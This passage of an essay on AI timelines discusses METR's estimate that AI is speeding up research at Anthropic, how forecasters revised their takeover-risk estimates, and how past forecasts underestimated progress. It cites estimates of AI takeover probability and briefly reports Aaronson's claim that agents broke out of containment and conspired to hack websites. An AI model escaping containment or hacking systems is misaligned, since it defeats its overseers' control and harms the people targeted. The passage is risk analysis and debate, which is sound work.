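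Bengio's explanation comes much closer to a pure preparation effect. He told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he and his colleagues used to think human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could arrive within a few years or decades. He called the shorter end, about five years, "really worrisome" because people would need longer to deal with the threats to democracy and national security.

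LeCun saw the same models and didn't become alarmed. Three laureates are too few to calculate anything from, but their different reactions show how little we can conclude from the speed of progress alone. Hinton took the new models as a discovery about what AI is, and Bengio took them to mean that less time was left. LeCun thought they were the wrong kind of AI to tell us much about what AI is or how much time is left.

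### METR's estimate

METR's study of AI research at Anthropic changed people's timelines more than any other news in 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent eleven weeks on internal data about Anthropic's released and unreleased models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in computing power couldn't explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI, although it thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

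The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. It also rests mostly on tasks with clear answers. Outsiders have to take a good deal on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

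Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the study, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a doubling of progress implies a much larger increase in what better methods contribute. A company can improve its models by using more computing power or by finding better methods. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If total progress doubles while computing power grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply three times as much as they did.

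Finding those methods takes researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the labor, so tripling it takes nine times as much labor. The easiest discoveries also run out sooner, so even more labor is needed. Cotra estimates about ten times as much, with wide uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. She called the study the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She wrote that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

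METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Faster progress meant the next models would arrive sooner, but it didn't make the July models any harder to control.

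### Who became more worried

The AI Futures Project reacted within a week. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI progress was now 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put the world about five months ahead of the group's scenario, *AI 2027*. They moved their forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They called for an immediate pause or a substantial slowdown.

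Kokotajlo, one of the group, was already among the most pessimistic people in the debate, so his reaction shows little about optimists. His conditional risk estimate was high before the news, which changed how soon he thought people would face that risk.

AI Impacts once interviewed Paul Christiano, who now heads the Alignment Research Center, as someone who expected AI to be safe by default. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. He puts the risk of AI taking over in that year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if companies go ahead at full speed.

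If nearly all of that risk comes from superintelligence, dividing 10% by a third gives a conditional risk of about 30%. In April 2023 he had put the chance that AI would ever take over at 22%. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since the older one averages over every possible date and the newer one allows for some slowing down. But the risk is higher for arrival next year than for arrival at an unspecified time, which is the pattern a preparation effect would produce. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes his view as a 50% chance of disaster if people press ahead as fast as they can, which would make the increase larger.

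Christiano's reasons also largely concern work that people haven't had time to do. He told Patel that AI companies' security is too weak to stop someone from stealing a dangerous model or the techniques behind it, so a company that paused at the critical moment might achieve nothing. He doubts that risk assessment and governance are mature enough for people to notice when things start to go wrong. He thinks no current approach to alignment has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect them. Mowshowitz says that, apart from the timing, this is close to the picture Christiano might have given in 2016. If so, Christiano became far more alarmed because of the timing, while his view of how AI works hardly changed, and Carla should expect the same to happen to her.

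The mathematician Olle Häggström also became more worried, though he had been worried for years. In *Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026), he responds to METR's study by calling for the emergency brakes more or less immediately. A week later, in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026), he writes that he is still shortening his timelines and that Christiano's interview has led him to shorten them further.

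### Who did not

Some people barely changed their views because they had already taken the faster progress into account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), says he made only minor changes to his views, and wonders why anyone needed three months of outside investigation to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about themselves. He puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that others have now gone too far in treating it as the default.

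Ege Erdil, by contrast, thinks the evidence isn't strong enough. He told Patel that he disagrees with Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself with a fixed supply of computing power and data. An intelligence explosion requires each improvement to make the next one easier to find, and this has to continue for many rounds before it stops. Erdil still thinks this is unlikely over the next three years. He also disagrees with Kokotajlo about how reassuring it is that current AI systems are mostly fairly nice. These are separate reasons for calm, so he could give up one and keep the other. He nonetheless agrees that the world needs a plan for a possible intelligence explosion and doesn't have one.

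Other people are unmoved because they don't see the acceleration in their own work. After Patel announced that he expected superintelligence by 2030, a reader named Jim asked whether Patel had a real job in which he used AI all day, because Jim did and had seen no such acceleration. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel agrees that today's models lack basic abilities to learn on the job, and says he has been making that point for a year and a half. AI could be useless for much of Jim's work and still transform AI research, where a computer can often check the result. Patel gives more weight to figures from inside AI companies. According to Patel, spending on coding agents by the heaviest tenth of users among OpenAI's researchers rose from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 in one summer. Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research work led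 by Claude rose from under 1% in February to more than 26% in August.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) is impatient with people who stay calm whatever happens. He recalls that twenty years ago, even his most skeptical colleagues would have said there would be plenty of warning before an AI takeover. They would have said the time to panic was when agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, and AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. Aaronson thinks all these signs have now appeared and that many of the same people have picked new ones to wait for.

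This is a problem for optimists who count on warning events, though not a complete refutation, because their argument depends on people recognizing a warning when it comes. A skeptic may have learned something since 2006, for example that a system can be very good at mathematics and very bad at running a small business. But someone who can't name any result that would change their mind isn't basing their optimism on long timelines.

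### Shorter timelines and the same confidence

Nobody prominent seems to have announced in November 2026 that they now expected AI much sooner and were as confident as ever of controlling it. The nearest recent example may be David Dalrymple, whose estimate of extinction risk fell sharply in January 2026, while AI was advancing quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor also remain cautiously optimistic despite the pace.

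The shortage may exist because almost everyone's confidence in control depends on time. Or perhaps people who expect short timelines and easy control have no reason to write urgent essays, whereas frightened people do. Patel's essay could belong to this missing category, since it is about dates, and a reader could accept all of it and still share Boris's view of the danger. The anonymous surveys, which don't depend on who chooses to publish, point more toward the second explanation. Thousands of researchers moved their dates earlier between 2022 and 2023, but their median risk estimate did not change.

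### The recent record of forecasts

How seriously Carla should take the possibility that AI arrives early depends partly on whether forecasters have been expecting it too late or too early. In 2025 and 2026, most of the errors people admitted to were in predicting slower progress than occurred.

In its eighth wave, the survey asked panelists for the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that eighteen days after the survey opened, and before it closed, METR tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos and got 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was most of the growth panelists had expected over eight months.

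In the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. This happened within a year. That doesn't prove the forecast wrong, since the estimate allowed for it happening early, but few of those experts can have expected it in 2026. Most of the panel's forecasts were also for much slower progress than the heads of AI companies were predicting at the time.

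People with much shorter timelines made the same kind of mistake. Three months before METR's study, the most aggressive version of the model used by Lifland and colleagues gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial one, according to Mowshowitz. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports a related error. Its author had expected AI to manage software tasks about four times longer when the results were easy to check than on METR's standard set, but the real figure was around twenty times. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a skeptical post, mocked people for deriving very short timelines from METR's earlier graphs, but a note its author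 added in 2026 says "It looks like I was wrong!"

These cases aren't a fair sample. Someone who expected too much progress has less reason to explain the mistake in a year of famous results, and nobody has yet scored a complete set of forecasts for the period. Several of the surprises also involve tasks whose results a computer can check, where AI improves fastest, so they are weaker evidence about when AI will be able to run a company or a war. METR's estimate, which accounts for much of the excitement, describes one company over one year.

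Still, forecasters with very different timelines have recently underestimated the pace of progress. If that continues, people will have less time to prepare than they now expect. The panel's median expert gives even odds of AGI by about 2057, so arrival in 2037 would remove twenty years of preparation. That would multiply the conditional risk by about 1.8 at the 3% a year suggested by the rough calculation above, and by about 3.4 at Carla's 6%.

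Mistakes in the other direction are also possible, and Mowshowitz advises people to prepare for both. He considers a plan bad if it depends on superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027, or on it not arriving by then. He hasn't seen any plan that would probably make superintelligence go well if somebody builds it in 2027.
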